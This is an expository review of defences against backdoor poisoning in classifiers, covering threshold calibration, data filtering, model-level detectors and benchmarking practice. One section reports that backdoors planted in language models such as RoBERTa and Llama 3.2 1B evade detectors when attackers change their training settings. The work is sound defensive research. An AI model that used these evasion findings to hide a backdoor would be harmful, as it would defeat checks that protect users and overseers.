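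In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) consider a defender who has no training data but knows what the trigger looks like. The defender adds the trigger to new images, fine-tunes the model on them to strengthen the backdoor, and records how the weights change. Subtracting a multiple of this change from the original weights weakens the backdoor. The defender uses the smallest multiple that reduces attack success on the new triggered images to 1% or less. This isn't oracle tuning if the defender really knows the trigger, but many defenders don't.

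Their experiments also show the danger of measuring only attack success. They ran the method of Schoepf and colleagues until attack success on these images fell below 1%. On CIFAR-10 models built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, the method worked well when 2% of the training data was poisoned, leaving accuracy at 98.4%. With 10% poisoned, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 27.1%, and with 20% poisoned, to 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. All three models met the 1% target, so a defender who measured only attack success would have accepted them. The test used much more poison and a stricter stopping level than the original benchmark, so the original settings might have done less damage.

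The method Mozafari and colleagues propose kept accuracy at about 98% on those three models. On smaller CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, it reduced attack success to about 1% but lowered accuracy by 16 to 28 points. The other method lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points on the same networks. A small clean set would have revealed the damage with either method.

Mozafari and colleagues did use clean data to tune SAP, one of the methods they compared with their own. SAP repairs models trained on wrongly labelled data. Its developers recommend setting its main parameter to 10,000, but this worked poorly at some rates of label noise, so Mozafari and colleagues tried 14 values and chose between them using correctly labelled images. They chose the settings for their own method without clean labels, so the tuning gave SAP information that their method didn't have. Using clean data was also sensible,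 because the aim with wrong labels is to recover accuracy. However, they used the same images to run SAP and to tune it, so the accuracy they measured while tuning may have been too high.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for text-summarising models that uses clean data to limit the damage from unlearning. The defender trains the model in reverse on the detected poisoned examples for at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, the defender tests the model on 500 clean examples using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. If the score falls below 95% of its original value (a relative accuracy budget of 5%), the defender goes back to the previous saved version.

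A defender with both clean data and identified poison can use the poison to check whether the repair has had an effect and the clean data to measure the loss of accuracy. For a BadNets attack on ten classes, the defender could strengthen the repair until the model gives the attacker's label to no more than 20% of the identified poison, and accept the result only if the loss of clean accuracy is within a set limit. If no setting passes both checks, the defender knows that this repair isn't good enough and can try another method or look for more of the poison.

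## Setting detection thresholds on clean data

A defender who screens inputs instead of repairing the model has to choose a threshold, the suspicion score above which the system rejects an input. Clean data are much more useful for choosing this threshold than for choosing repair strength. A false alarm is a clean input that the system rejects, so the defender can measure the false-alarm rate on clean inputs alone, even unlabelled ones, without knowing the trigger or the reference accuracy.

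Screening still lowers accuracy, because a rejected clean input counts as an error. Suppose a model classifies 93% of clean inputs correctly, and the screen rejects 5% of them regardless of whether the model would have been right. Clean accuracy then falls to 88.4%. A defender willing to lose at most two points of accuracy could accept a false-alarm rate of only about 2%.

### Choosing the threshold by rank

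Let α be the false-alarm rate the defender will accept.

1. The defender runs *n* clean inputs through the screen and records a score for each, with higher scores meaning more suspicious.
2. The defender sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The threshold is the score with rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In use, the system rejects any input that scores above the threshold.

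With 500 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the rank is 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, which rounds up to 476, so the threshold is the 476th-lowest score. The sorted scores leave 501 places where a new score could fall, counting both ends, and a new clean input is equally likely to land in any of them. Of these places, 25 are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 25/501, or 4.99%. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as new clean inputs resemble the calibration inputs. Very low rates require more data. At α = 0.1%, the formula gives rank 501, which doesn't exist in a set of 500, and the smallest set that works has 999 inputs.

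The 4.99% is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. With any one set, the threshold may be too low or too high by chance. If the scores have no ties, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *k* and *k*, where *k* is the rank. For the 476th of 500 scores, the rate lies between 3.3% and 7.1% in 95% of cases, and it has a 47% chance of exceeding 5%. A defender who wants more certainty can choose a higher rank. The last column of the table gives the lowest rank that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with at least 95% confidence.

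| Clean inputs | Rank for 5% on average | 95% range of the actual rate | Rank for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th | 1.6% to 9.9% | 99th |
| 500 | 476th | 3.3% to 7.1% | 484th |
| 1,000 | 951st | 3.7% to 6.4% | 962nd |
| 2,500 | 2,376th | 4.2% to 5.9% | 2,394th |

### A guarantee for one calibration set

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), build a screen on the same idea, which statisticians call conformal prediction. Their defender can query the model and read its internal representation of each input, but can't change the model or see its training data. By default the defender has 1,000 clean inputs. The defender chooses α and also δ, the acceptable chance that the false-alarm rate is above α after all. The threshold is the score at which the share of calibration inputs at or below it reaches

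1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

The researchers prove that the false-alarm rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and future clean inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the scores are independent and have no ties.

The square root is a safety margin. With δ at 5%, it is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and 6.1 points for 500. A defender with 1,000 inputs who accepts 5% false alarms would therefore set the threshold at the 993rd score, which flags only about 0.8% of clean inputs on average. Fewer false alarms are welcome, but the higher threshold also lets more triggered inputs through. The theorem needs at least 738 inputs to offer a guarantee at 5%. With 500, the margin is larger than α, so there is no guarantee and the method falls back on the highest calibration score.

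The margin is this large because the inequality behind it covers every possible threshold at once. A defender who fixes one rank in advance can instead use the last column of the table, where the 962nd of 1,000 scores or the 484th of 500 gives the same 95% confidence.

The screen's score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the average clean one, with less weight on directions in which clean inputs vary a lot. Estimating this variation from 1,000 inputs is unstable because the representations have many dimensions, so Xian and colleagues blend the estimate with a simpler one. They also choose the blend on clean data, by splitting the clean set in two, calculating the average and variation from the larger part, and looking for a blend at which a statistical test finds no difference between the scores of the two parts.

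After choosing the blend, however, they use the same clean inputs to define what is normal and to set the threshold. Inputs that helped define normality tend to look more normal than new ones, so the threshold may be too low and the real false-alarm rate higher than stated. As with repairs, the defender can avoid this by using separate images for the two steps.

In tests with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ten on traffic signs, the average false-alarm rate over ten repetitions matched the theoretical limit. This supports the method on average, but doesn't show how far the rate deviates from that limit for a single calibration set.

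### What clean inputs leave unknown

Calibration uses no triggered inputs, so it doesn't measure the detection rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the screen rejects. Xian and colleagues point out that proving anything about this rate requires assumptions about what triggered inputs look like.

Their own results show how much it can vary. They measure detection by the AUC, the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares their screen with STRIP, an older method that blends each input with clean images. TaCT and Adaptive Patch are attacks designed to be harder to detect.

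| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Newer screen, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, traffic signs | Newer screen, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| TaCT | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

As a rough guide, suppose the clean and triggered scores follow normal curves of equal width, and the defender allows 5% false alarms. An AUC of 0.99 then corresponds to a detection rate of about 95%, an AUC of 0.92 to 63%, and an AUC of 0.71 to 19%. At 0.39, the screen would catch about 2% of triggered inputs, fewer than the 5% it would catch by rejecting inputs at random at the same rate. In all four cases, the defender would see the same 5% false alarms on clean data. The defender also can't use clean data to choose between the two screens, since both can meet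 any false-alarm target.

Defenders can't choose α from clean data alone either. They have to guess how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, just as they do when setting an accuracy budget.

The guarantee fails if the inputs change after calibration. Suppose clean scores follow a normal curve and a new camera raises all of them by half a standard deviation. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%, or to 26% if the shift is one standard deviation. A change in the mix of inputs can also raise the rate. If all the false alarms come from one class that makes up a tenth of the calibration set, the screen is rejecting half of that class. The overall rate would triple to 15% if the class later made up 30% of inputs.

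A defender can watch for this by tracking the share of inputs the screen rejects in use. When attacks are rare, nearly all rejections are false alarms, so a jump from 5% to 12% probably means the inputs have changed. It could also mean an attack, and someone would have to check a sample of the rejected inputs to tell which.

Poison in the calibration set causes the opposite problem, a threshold that is too high. Suppose 10 of the 500 calibration inputs contain the trigger and get the ten highest scores, taking 10 of the 24 places above the threshold. The false-alarm rate then falls to about 3%, and some triggered inputs with lower scores may get through. Human inspectors left 9.5% contamination when the poisoned images had correct labels. At that rate, 47 or 48 of the 500 calibration inputs would be poisoned. Even if the screen scored all of them above every clean image, the threshold would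 fall in the middle of the triggered scores, and about half of all triggered inputs would pass.

### How much training data to discard

Filters for training data often remove a fixed share of the examples instead of using a score threshold. The right share depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a model on the suspect data. For each class, they find the direction in which the model's internal representations of the examples vary most, and score each example by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. A trigger tends to produce a strong, consistent signal in the representations, so poisoned examples often get the highest scores. The defender supplies an upper limit, ε, on the number of poisoned examples, removes the 1.5 × ε highest-scoring examples from every class,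 and trains a new model on the rest.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments have 5,000 clean images in each of the ten classes. If the defender sets ε at 500, the filter removes 750 images per class, 7,500 in total. If an attacker poisoned 500 images in one class, at most 500 of the removed images are poisoned, so the defender loses at least 7,000 clean images, 14% of the clean data. If the defender sets ε at 250, the filter removes 375 images from the poisoned class and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. That can be enough for a working backdoor, since *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that several powerful attacks succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned examples.

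Tran and colleagues report that their filter often removes all the poison and brings misclassification of triggered images to within 1% of a clean model's rate. However, they use ε both for the actual number of poisoned images in their attacks and for the defender's upper limit on that number, so the defence may have received the true number, which a real defender wouldn't have.

Their theory also shows why rare poison is harder to filter. Let ε now stand for the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the clean and poisoned groups in any direction. The researchers prove that the filter can separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, which is 60σ² for 10% poison and 600σ² for 1%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may still work when the groups are closer together. Low rates matter in practice,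 since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports 100% attack success on code models with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so they isolate only 1% of the data, assuming the attacker has poisoned much more. They then rely on unlearning to remove the influence of the remaining poisoned examples. To make poisoned examples easier to find, the method pushes an example's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5 early in training. Clean examples tend to stay near that level, while poisoned ones, which the model learns faster, drop below it. The paper reports that isolating 1% was effective even when half the data was poisoned.

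The assumption is less safe when there is little poison. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, four of six attacks came close to 100% success with 250 images (0.5%) poisoned. A defender who isolates 500 images would then include at least 250 clean ones. If nothing is poisoned, all 500 are clean, and the earlier *Trap and Replace* experiment showed that unlearning them can greatly reduce accuracy.

HARVEY, the method proposed in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, has no fixed share. The defender first trains a model normally and takes the half of the data that it fits best. A second model then learns this half and unlearns the other, which makes it good at recognising the backdoor and poor at everything else. The defender splits the whole dataset again using this model and repeats the process. The loss used for splitting is

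*C* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to an example's label and *C* is a constant. The cutoff is *C*/2, so an example counts as suspicious when *p* is above one half, whatever the value of *C*. If more of the data is poisoned, more examples can cross this line, and the defender doesn't need to know how many to expect. A further step rescues clean images of the target class before final training.

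The paper compares HARVEY with four other defences on CIFAR-10, using six attacks and a small network.

| Defence | How it splits the data | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.6% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Fixed share | 82.8% | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| DBD | Fixed share | 69.3% | 39.3% | 100% |
| D-ST | Fixed share | 87.3% | 82.9% | 100% |
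| CBD | Adaptive | 85.9% | 15.0% | 85.1% |
| HARVEY | Adaptive | 88.9% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

An adaptive split isn't enough by itself, since CBD also has one and failed against the Blended attack. HARVEY does well partly because it discards a lot of clean data. Against WaNet, it found 99.5% of the 5,000 poisoned images but also discarded about 5,000 clean ones, and clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower than the undefended model's. The main comparison used a poisoning rate of 10% for five attacks and 5% for the sixth, so it doesn't show how well the split adapts when only 0.5% of the data is poisoned, or none.

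The paper also tested a different loss, with a cutoff of 5.0. Against WaNet, clean accuracy dropped from 93.6% to 89.8% on a larger network. The paper notes that a better cutoff would improve the result, but that finding one requires knowing which examples are poisoned, which would make it oracle tuning.

Some recent filters still rely on cutoffs set by hand. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, divide each class into two clusters. They keep the whole class if the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of it and the class is no more than 1.5 times the median class size. Otherwise they mark the tighter cluster as suspicious, even if the class is clean. A later step tries to recover useful examples from that cluster, which limits the harm from a wrong cutoff.

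A defender with a reserved clean set may be able to avoid guessing the share by applying the rank method to the training data. The defender adds 500 trusted examples to the suspect data, trains a model on everything, and discards any suspect example that scores as more suspicious than 95% of the trusted ones. The trusted examples have to go through training as well, because a model fits examples it has trained on better than new ones. If *d* is the share of suspect data beyond the cutoff, the poisoned share is at least about

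(*d* − α) / (1 − α)

With α = 5% and *d* = 14%, the estimate is 9.5%. Its accuracy depends on how closely the trusted examples match the clean part of the suspect data, and it misses any poison that doesn't look suspicious.

### Deciding whether a whole model is backdoored

A model detector gives each model one score, and a false alarm is a clean model that it flags as backdoored. Scoring one suspect model on 500 clean images therefore gives the defender one score, not 500. To set a 5% false-alarm rate by rank, the defender would need at least 19 clean models trained in much the same way as the suspect model. Few defenders have these, and a defender with enough clean data to train them could use one of them instead of the suspect model.

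In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the classes within one model. For each class, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. In one backdoored traffic-sign model, the median pattern size was 64.5 and the typical deviation from it was 13.2. The pattern for class 33 measured 16.1, or 3.65 deviations below the median. The method flags any class beyond a fixed cutoff of 2 deviations.

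A fixed cutoff doesn't give a fixed false-alarm rate. If pattern sizes in a clean model followed a normal curve and the classes were independent, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two deviations below the median. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be about 21% with ten classes and 63% with the traffic-sign dataset's 43. Real pattern sizes may not follow a normal curve, so only tests on clean models would show the true rate.

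Lukas and Kerschbaum raise two other objections. An attacker can evade the cutoff by choosing a trigger that is large by this measure but hard to notice, such as a faint reflection over the whole image. A small pattern can also make the model predict a clean class. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, the search produced a pattern that looked like an airplane and made the model answer "airplane", although no attacker had planted it.

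Their calibrated version compares the suspect model with a repaired copy. It searches for a pattern that fools the suspect model but not the copy, and scores each class by the difference in the pattern's success rate between the two. Natural weaknesses should affect both models and largely cancel out. The algorithm as printed subtracts the copy's accuracy on the patterned images, which would give a perfectly repaired backdoor a score of zero. The researchers presumably meant to subtract the pattern's success rate on the copy.

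This calibration reduces the influence of natural weaknesses, but it doesn't set a false-alarm rate. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect a difference in success rates to make choosing a threshold easier, but they report results as AUCs, which need no threshold. For six attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUC of 0.76 would catch only about a quarter of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate. On ImageNet, four attacks had AUCs of 0.95 or more and the other two had 0.55 and 0.63, but they trained only a few models for each setting. They could calculate these AUCs because they trained both clean and backdoored models and knew which were which.

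*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* sets a false-alarm rate without any clean models. The paper considers labelled examples of clean and backdoored models unrealistic. Its detector examines every ordered pair of classes and finds a small change that moves most images of one class into the other. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs. If there is a backdoor with a single target class, at most nine pairs are involved, so the detector leaves out the nine that need the smallest changes and fits a Gamma distribution to the reciprocals of the other 81 sizes. The fit allows for the fact that some or all of the nine may be normal. The detector then calculates

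1 − *G*(*r*)⁹⁰

where *r* is the largest reciprocal and *G*(*r*) is the chance that a normal pair has a reciprocal no larger than *r*. The result is the chance of seeing a value this extreme somewhere among 90 normal pairs. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector should flag 5% of clean models.

Unlike the fixed cutoff of 2, this calculation accounts for the number of comparisons. But it assumes that the Gamma distribution holds far beyond the data. The detector flags a pair only if about one normal pair in 1,750 would be as extreme, and it has 81 pairs to estimate that from. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, although many share a class. The 5% is therefore a prediction from a statistical model, and the defender would still need clean classifiers to check it.

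### Detectors and unfamiliar training settings

Defenders can also collect example models, some clean and some backdoored, and use them to choose the cutoff or train a detector. The results depend on how closely the examples resemble what a real attacker would produce. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* by changing how the attacker trains the model.

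They examined three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS both try to reconstruct the trigger, while Meta Classifier learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones using summary statistics of their weights, such as each layer's average and maximum. All three did reasonably well on a standard benchmark of 140 models that judge whether text is positive or negative, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught |
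|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta Classifier | 100% | 69% |

The researchers then planted backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a language model used for classifying text, with three kinds of training. In moderate training, they poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once attack success reached 70%. In conservative training, they poisoned 0.5% of the data, halved the moderate learning rate, and also stopped at 70%. In aggressive training, they poisoned 3% of the data, used five times the moderate learning rate, and continued for 200 passes through the data.

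They compared the results across all 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. In 12 of them, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. On a hate-speech dataset, the share of backdoored models that Meta Classifier detected fell from 100% to 0%. The researchers also adapted Meta Classifier to Llama 3.2 1B, a small text-generating model. The adapted version detected 77% of the backdoored models after moderate training, 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training.

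The defender could not have noticed the backdoor from clean accuracy. For RoBERTa-Base, clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% under all three kinds of training, within two points of a clean model. The attacker lost little effectiveness, since even the conservatively trained backdoors worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs.

A trigger-reconstruction detector flags a model if it finds a pattern whose loss is below a cutoff, meaning that the pattern reliably produces the target label. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. A cutoff chosen on moderately trained models could therefore miss the conservative backdoor even if the search found the exact trigger. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar patterns, so there is little to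 guide the search towards the trigger, and changing the cutoff doesn't help.

The researchers suggest choosing the loss cutoff using backdoored models trained in more varied ways, and adding aggressively trained ones to Meta Classifier's examples. This should help against the training settings the defender includes, but an attacker can try others. A cutoff loose enough to catch a loss of 5.0 may also flag many clean models, so the defender needs varied clean models too. Building such a collection takes a lot of compute. The researchers trained 100 models for Meta Classifier, half of them poisoned, and limited the Llama test to the 1B version because the method needs hundreds of saved models. If a company can monitor a model in use, they suggest that catching triggered inputs as they arrive may be more reliable than trying to certify the model beforehand.

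## Comparing defences fairly

A defender chooses settings for one defence and one suspect model, but a researcher comparing defences has to choose settings for all of them, and those choices can decide which defence comes out ahead. For example, when both selection rules described earlier were used with Selective Synaptic Dampening, one removed more of the backdoor and preserved more accuracy than the other. A researcher who used the better rule for one defence and the worse rule for another would be comparing the rules as much as the defences.

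### Four ways to choose settings

The simplest option is to run every defence with its published default settings. This assumes that the defaults suit new datasets, networks and attacks, and it favours defences whose developers tested them in similar conditions. The advantage is greatest for a new defence if its developers chose the defaults on the same benchmark they now use for the comparison.

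A researcher can also tune each defence against one attack with a known trigger, then reuse the settings against every other attack. This assumes that other backdoors respond similarly to the defence, so it favours defences for which that is true.

The third option gives every defence the same reserved clean set and the same selection rule, such as an accuracy budget. This assumes that the defender has clean labels and that a larger loss of accuracy means a more thorough repair. It gives little help in tuning a method like Neural Cleanse, which hardly lowers accuracy at any setting. It also favours repairs that need no clean data to run, because they leave the whole set for tuning.

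The last option is oracle tuning, in which the researcher picks the settings that work best against the test attacks. It favours defences with many settings to try, partly through luck. Suppose the settings make no difference, and the attack success rate after repair varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five runs will be about 5.8 points below the average, and the best of 20 about 9.3 points. No defender could tune this way, but the result is a useful estimate of the best a defence could do.

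The next table shows invented figures for two defences, each with three settings. The suspect model starts at 93% clean accuracy, and the defender accepts a loss of up to two percentage points. The practice attack is the one whose trigger the defender knows.

| Setting (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Practice attack success | Test attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mild | 92.5% | 10% | 5% |
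| A, medium (default) | 91.8% | 2% | 15% |
| A, strong | 90.6% | 1% | 10% |
| B, mild | 92.4% | 50% | 60% |
| B, medium | 91.9% | 1% | 30% |
| B, strong (default) | 91.3% | 4% | 8% |

A's strong setting exceeds the budget, so the researcher can't select it. Which defence performs better then depends on how the researcher chooses among the remaining five settings.

| How the researcher chooses | Test attack success, A | Test attack success, B | Better defence |
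|---|---|---|---|
| Published defaults | 15% | 8% | B |
| Lowest success for the practice attack | 15% | 30% | A |
| Strongest setting within the budget | 15% | 8% | B |
| Oracle tuning | 5% | 8% | A |

The defences and the attack are the same in every row, and all the selected settings are within the budget. A paper that reported only one row could therefore recommend either defence, depending on which row it was.

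### A large comparison at default settings

Before running a large test of default settings, Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most papers compared their defence with five or six others. About 58% considered an attacker who knows how the defence works.

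The survey also found that many papers leave out figures that readers need to judge the tuning. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success rates, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Without it, readers can't tell whether a defence that removed the backdoor was set so strong that it also damaged the model. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time.

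In their own experiments, the researchers ran 15 defences with the default settings in each defence's official code. They used five attacks, four networks and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and also tested each defence on unpoisoned data. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table gives average clean accuracy for some of the defences, followed by attack success where the data was poisoned. PDB plants the defender's own harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. BadExpert screens inputs using a model that has kept only the backdoor. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to the last few layers of a network, then retrains those layers on clean images.

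| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison | CIFAR-100, 1% poison | ImageNet-1K, no poison | ImageNet-1K, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | 69.4% | – |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 68.3% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% / 36.7% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% / 18.1% | 14.7% | 14.6% / 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 1.2% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
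| META-SIFT | 12.6% | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.9% | 70.8% / 0.2% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% / 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.8% / 57.3% |

The averages cover only the runs that worked, which may be why BadExpert appears to improve accuracy. The researchers rate Neural Attention Distillation and PDB as the best overall on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, however, Neural Attention Distillation left the model unusable and PDB didn't finish within ten hours. Only META-SIFT removed the backdoor from ImageNet-1K models and kept them accurate.

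The 50% attack success for Neural Attention Distillation on ImageNet-1K is misleading. With 1,000 classes, a model that predicts the same class for every image is right about 0.1% of the time. Its measured attack success is 100% if that class is the attacker's target and zero otherwise. The 50% average therefore probably means that half the ruined models always predicted the target class. The average was also 50% on unpoisoned data, where there was no backdoor to remove.

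Chance also affects the rankings. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A gap of a few points between two defences in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

### A consistency score that ignores accuracy

To measure how well a defence carries over from one dataset to another, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score. They run the same experiment on *D* datasets and calculate

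(1/*D*) × Σ |*S*ᵢ − *S̄*|

where *S*ᵢ is the attack success rate on dataset *i* and *S̄* is the average over the datasets. The defence's score is the average of this figure over all experiments, and a lower score means more consistent results. If attack success after a defence is 10%, 20% and 90% on three datasets, the average is 40%. The results differ from it by 30, 20 and 50 points, so the score is 33.3.

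The score's weakness is that it measures neither clean accuracy nor how high attack success is. A defence that leaves attack success at 95% on every dataset gets a perfect score of zero. So does one that ruins every model's clean accuracy, as long as the models never predict the target class.

PDB, I-BAU, and Trap and Replace all scored close to zero. Abad and colleagues point out that PDB failed to run on ImageNet-1K and that the other two reduced accuracy there to almost nothing. "Almost nothing" describes I-BAU's average accuracies of 1% to 2% better than Trap and Replace's 12% to 15%, but nobody would deploy models with accuracy this low. A researcher could make the score more useful by counting any run that exceeds the accuracy budget as a failure and reporting the number of failures beside the score.

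### The case for default settings

Abad and colleagues call using default settings the "only fair (and realistic)" option. Since most papers don't explain how to choose settings for an unfamiliar case, someone who downloads a defence will probably run it with its defaults. Using the same policy for every defence also stops researchers from tuning their favourites more carefully. However, Abad and colleagues admit that using defaults probably led them to underestimate several defences. Their guidelines allow tuning if every defence gets the same effort, and recommend that developers tune and validate their defences on several datasets.

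Using default settings also saves a lot of computing time. If Abad and colleagues had tried 20 settings in every experiment, their experiments would have taken about 3,400 days (more than nine years) instead of 170.

The argument that defaults are fair is weaker, because somebody tuned each default on a particular dataset, usually while looking at attack success. *Trap and Replace* tested replacing one, three or five layers on CIFAR-10. Against the Blended attack, attack success was 97.4%, 10.6% and 3.0% respectively, and clean accuracy was 88.0%, 83.8% and 75.0%. The default is three, a sensible compromise that nobody could have recognised without the trigger. Anyone who uses this default on ImageNet-1K is relying on knowledge of attack success from a different dataset.

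I-BAU's defaults come from tests on a small network. *Trap and Replace* found that they worked poorly on a larger one, so it tried 15 combinations of two learning rates. The best combination averaged 79.8% clean accuracy and 9.8% attack success across ten attacks on CIFAR-10. This suggests that some of I-BAU's poor results in the large comparison came from its defaults, although CIFAR-100 is also a harder dataset.

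But tuning doesn't always help. The same researchers carefully tuned I-BAU and another repair, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, on a subset of ImageNet with only 12 classes, and couldn't get reasonable results from either. Some of the collapses on ImageNet-1K may therefore be failures of the methods themselves.

*Trap and Replace* also mixes different ways of tuning in a single results table. The researchers tried 15 combinations of settings for I-BAU and five values for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and kept whichever gave the best "overall performance", which seems to mean results against the attacks in the test. For Neural Attention Distillation and Anti-Backdoor Learning, they used the published settings, because those papers had used the same networks. Average attack success was 9.8% for I-BAU and 10.3% for Anti-Backdoor Learning. This half-point difference is weak evidence about which is better,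 since only I-BAU was retuned of the two. The new method's lead is more convincing, with average attack success of 4.75%.

Results for Neural Attention Distillation suggest that the amount of accuracy a defence is allowed to lose can matter even more than its settings. In the *Trap and Replace* tests, the defence reduced average attack success from 98.0% to 14.8% but lowered accuracy by about ten points. Lukas and Kerschbaum used the same share of clean data, 5% of the training set, but limited the accuracy loss to two points, and attack success for BadNets was still 98%. In the comparison by Abad and colleagues, it was one of the two best defences on CIFAR-100, where it lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data by more than 11 points. The networks, attacks and training settings differed, so the limit on accuracy loss may not be the whole explanation. But all three results are consistent with a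 defence that works only when the defender accepts a large loss of accuracy, and a reader could rank it near the top or the bottom depending on the paper.

BackdoorBench aims to prevent such differences by testing 12 defences under standard conditions. But the pruning defence that it tunes on test results has an advantage unless the others are tuned the same way.

### Tuning on one known attack

In the search described earlier, Lukas and Kerschbaum made a serious attempt to treat every defence equally without using the real trigger. They tried more than 20 configurations of each defence on a planted BadNets backdoor, then tested the chosen settings against six attacks.

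The results are attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, and show how well settings chosen on one simple attack work against others. The adaptive attacks give some triggered images their correct labels to make the backdoor harder to find. The adversarial attack uses noise designed to fool a similar network.

| Test attack | Before repair | Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair | Fine-tuning with weight decay | Neural Cleanse |
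|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| Adaptive patch | 100% | 0% | 12% | 53% |
| Adaptive blend | 94% | 0% | 45% | 72% |
| Adversarial | 98% | 1% | 64% | 95% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 38% | 3% | 6% | 26% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 29% | 4% | 14% | 28% |

Fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse did equally well against BadNets, the type of attack used to choose their settings. Against the adversarial attack, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 64% and Neural Cleanse had almost no effect, a difference that a defender could not have seen from the BadNets results alone. With 1,250 clean images, fine-tuning left at most 13% for any attack, so its poor result was partly due to a lack of data.

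Lukas and Kerschbaum's own repair worked well against all six attacks, but its lead was much smaller on ImageNet. With 1% of the clean data, it left the two adaptive attacks at 44% and 48%, while fine-tuning left them at 44% and 66%. Each figure comes from a single run.

BadNets was one of the six test attacks and was also used to tune the defences' settings. Excluding it from the final average would better show how well those settings transfer to other attacks. Fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 28% across the other five attacks, about twice its rate on BadNets.

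Settings may not transfer even when the dataset and network design stay the same. For fine-pruning, the search chose a pruning rate of 96% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on ImageNet. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* had to cut the ImageNet rate to 0.1%, though it lists the inherited rate as 10%, not 73%. The setting may not have transferred because Lukas and Kerschbaum planted their ImageNet backdoors by further training a finished model, whereas the later study trained its models from scratch.

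The amount of clean data also changes the best settings. When *Universal Backdoor Attacks* tested fine-tuning with more clean images, it raised the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001.

### Tests on unpoisoned data

Most of the 183 papers don't discuss what happens if someone applies the defence to clean data. *Trap and Replace* uses the same settings whether or not the data is poisoned. With those settings, Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data by 17 points, Trap and Replace by 5.9, and I-BAU by 4.4.

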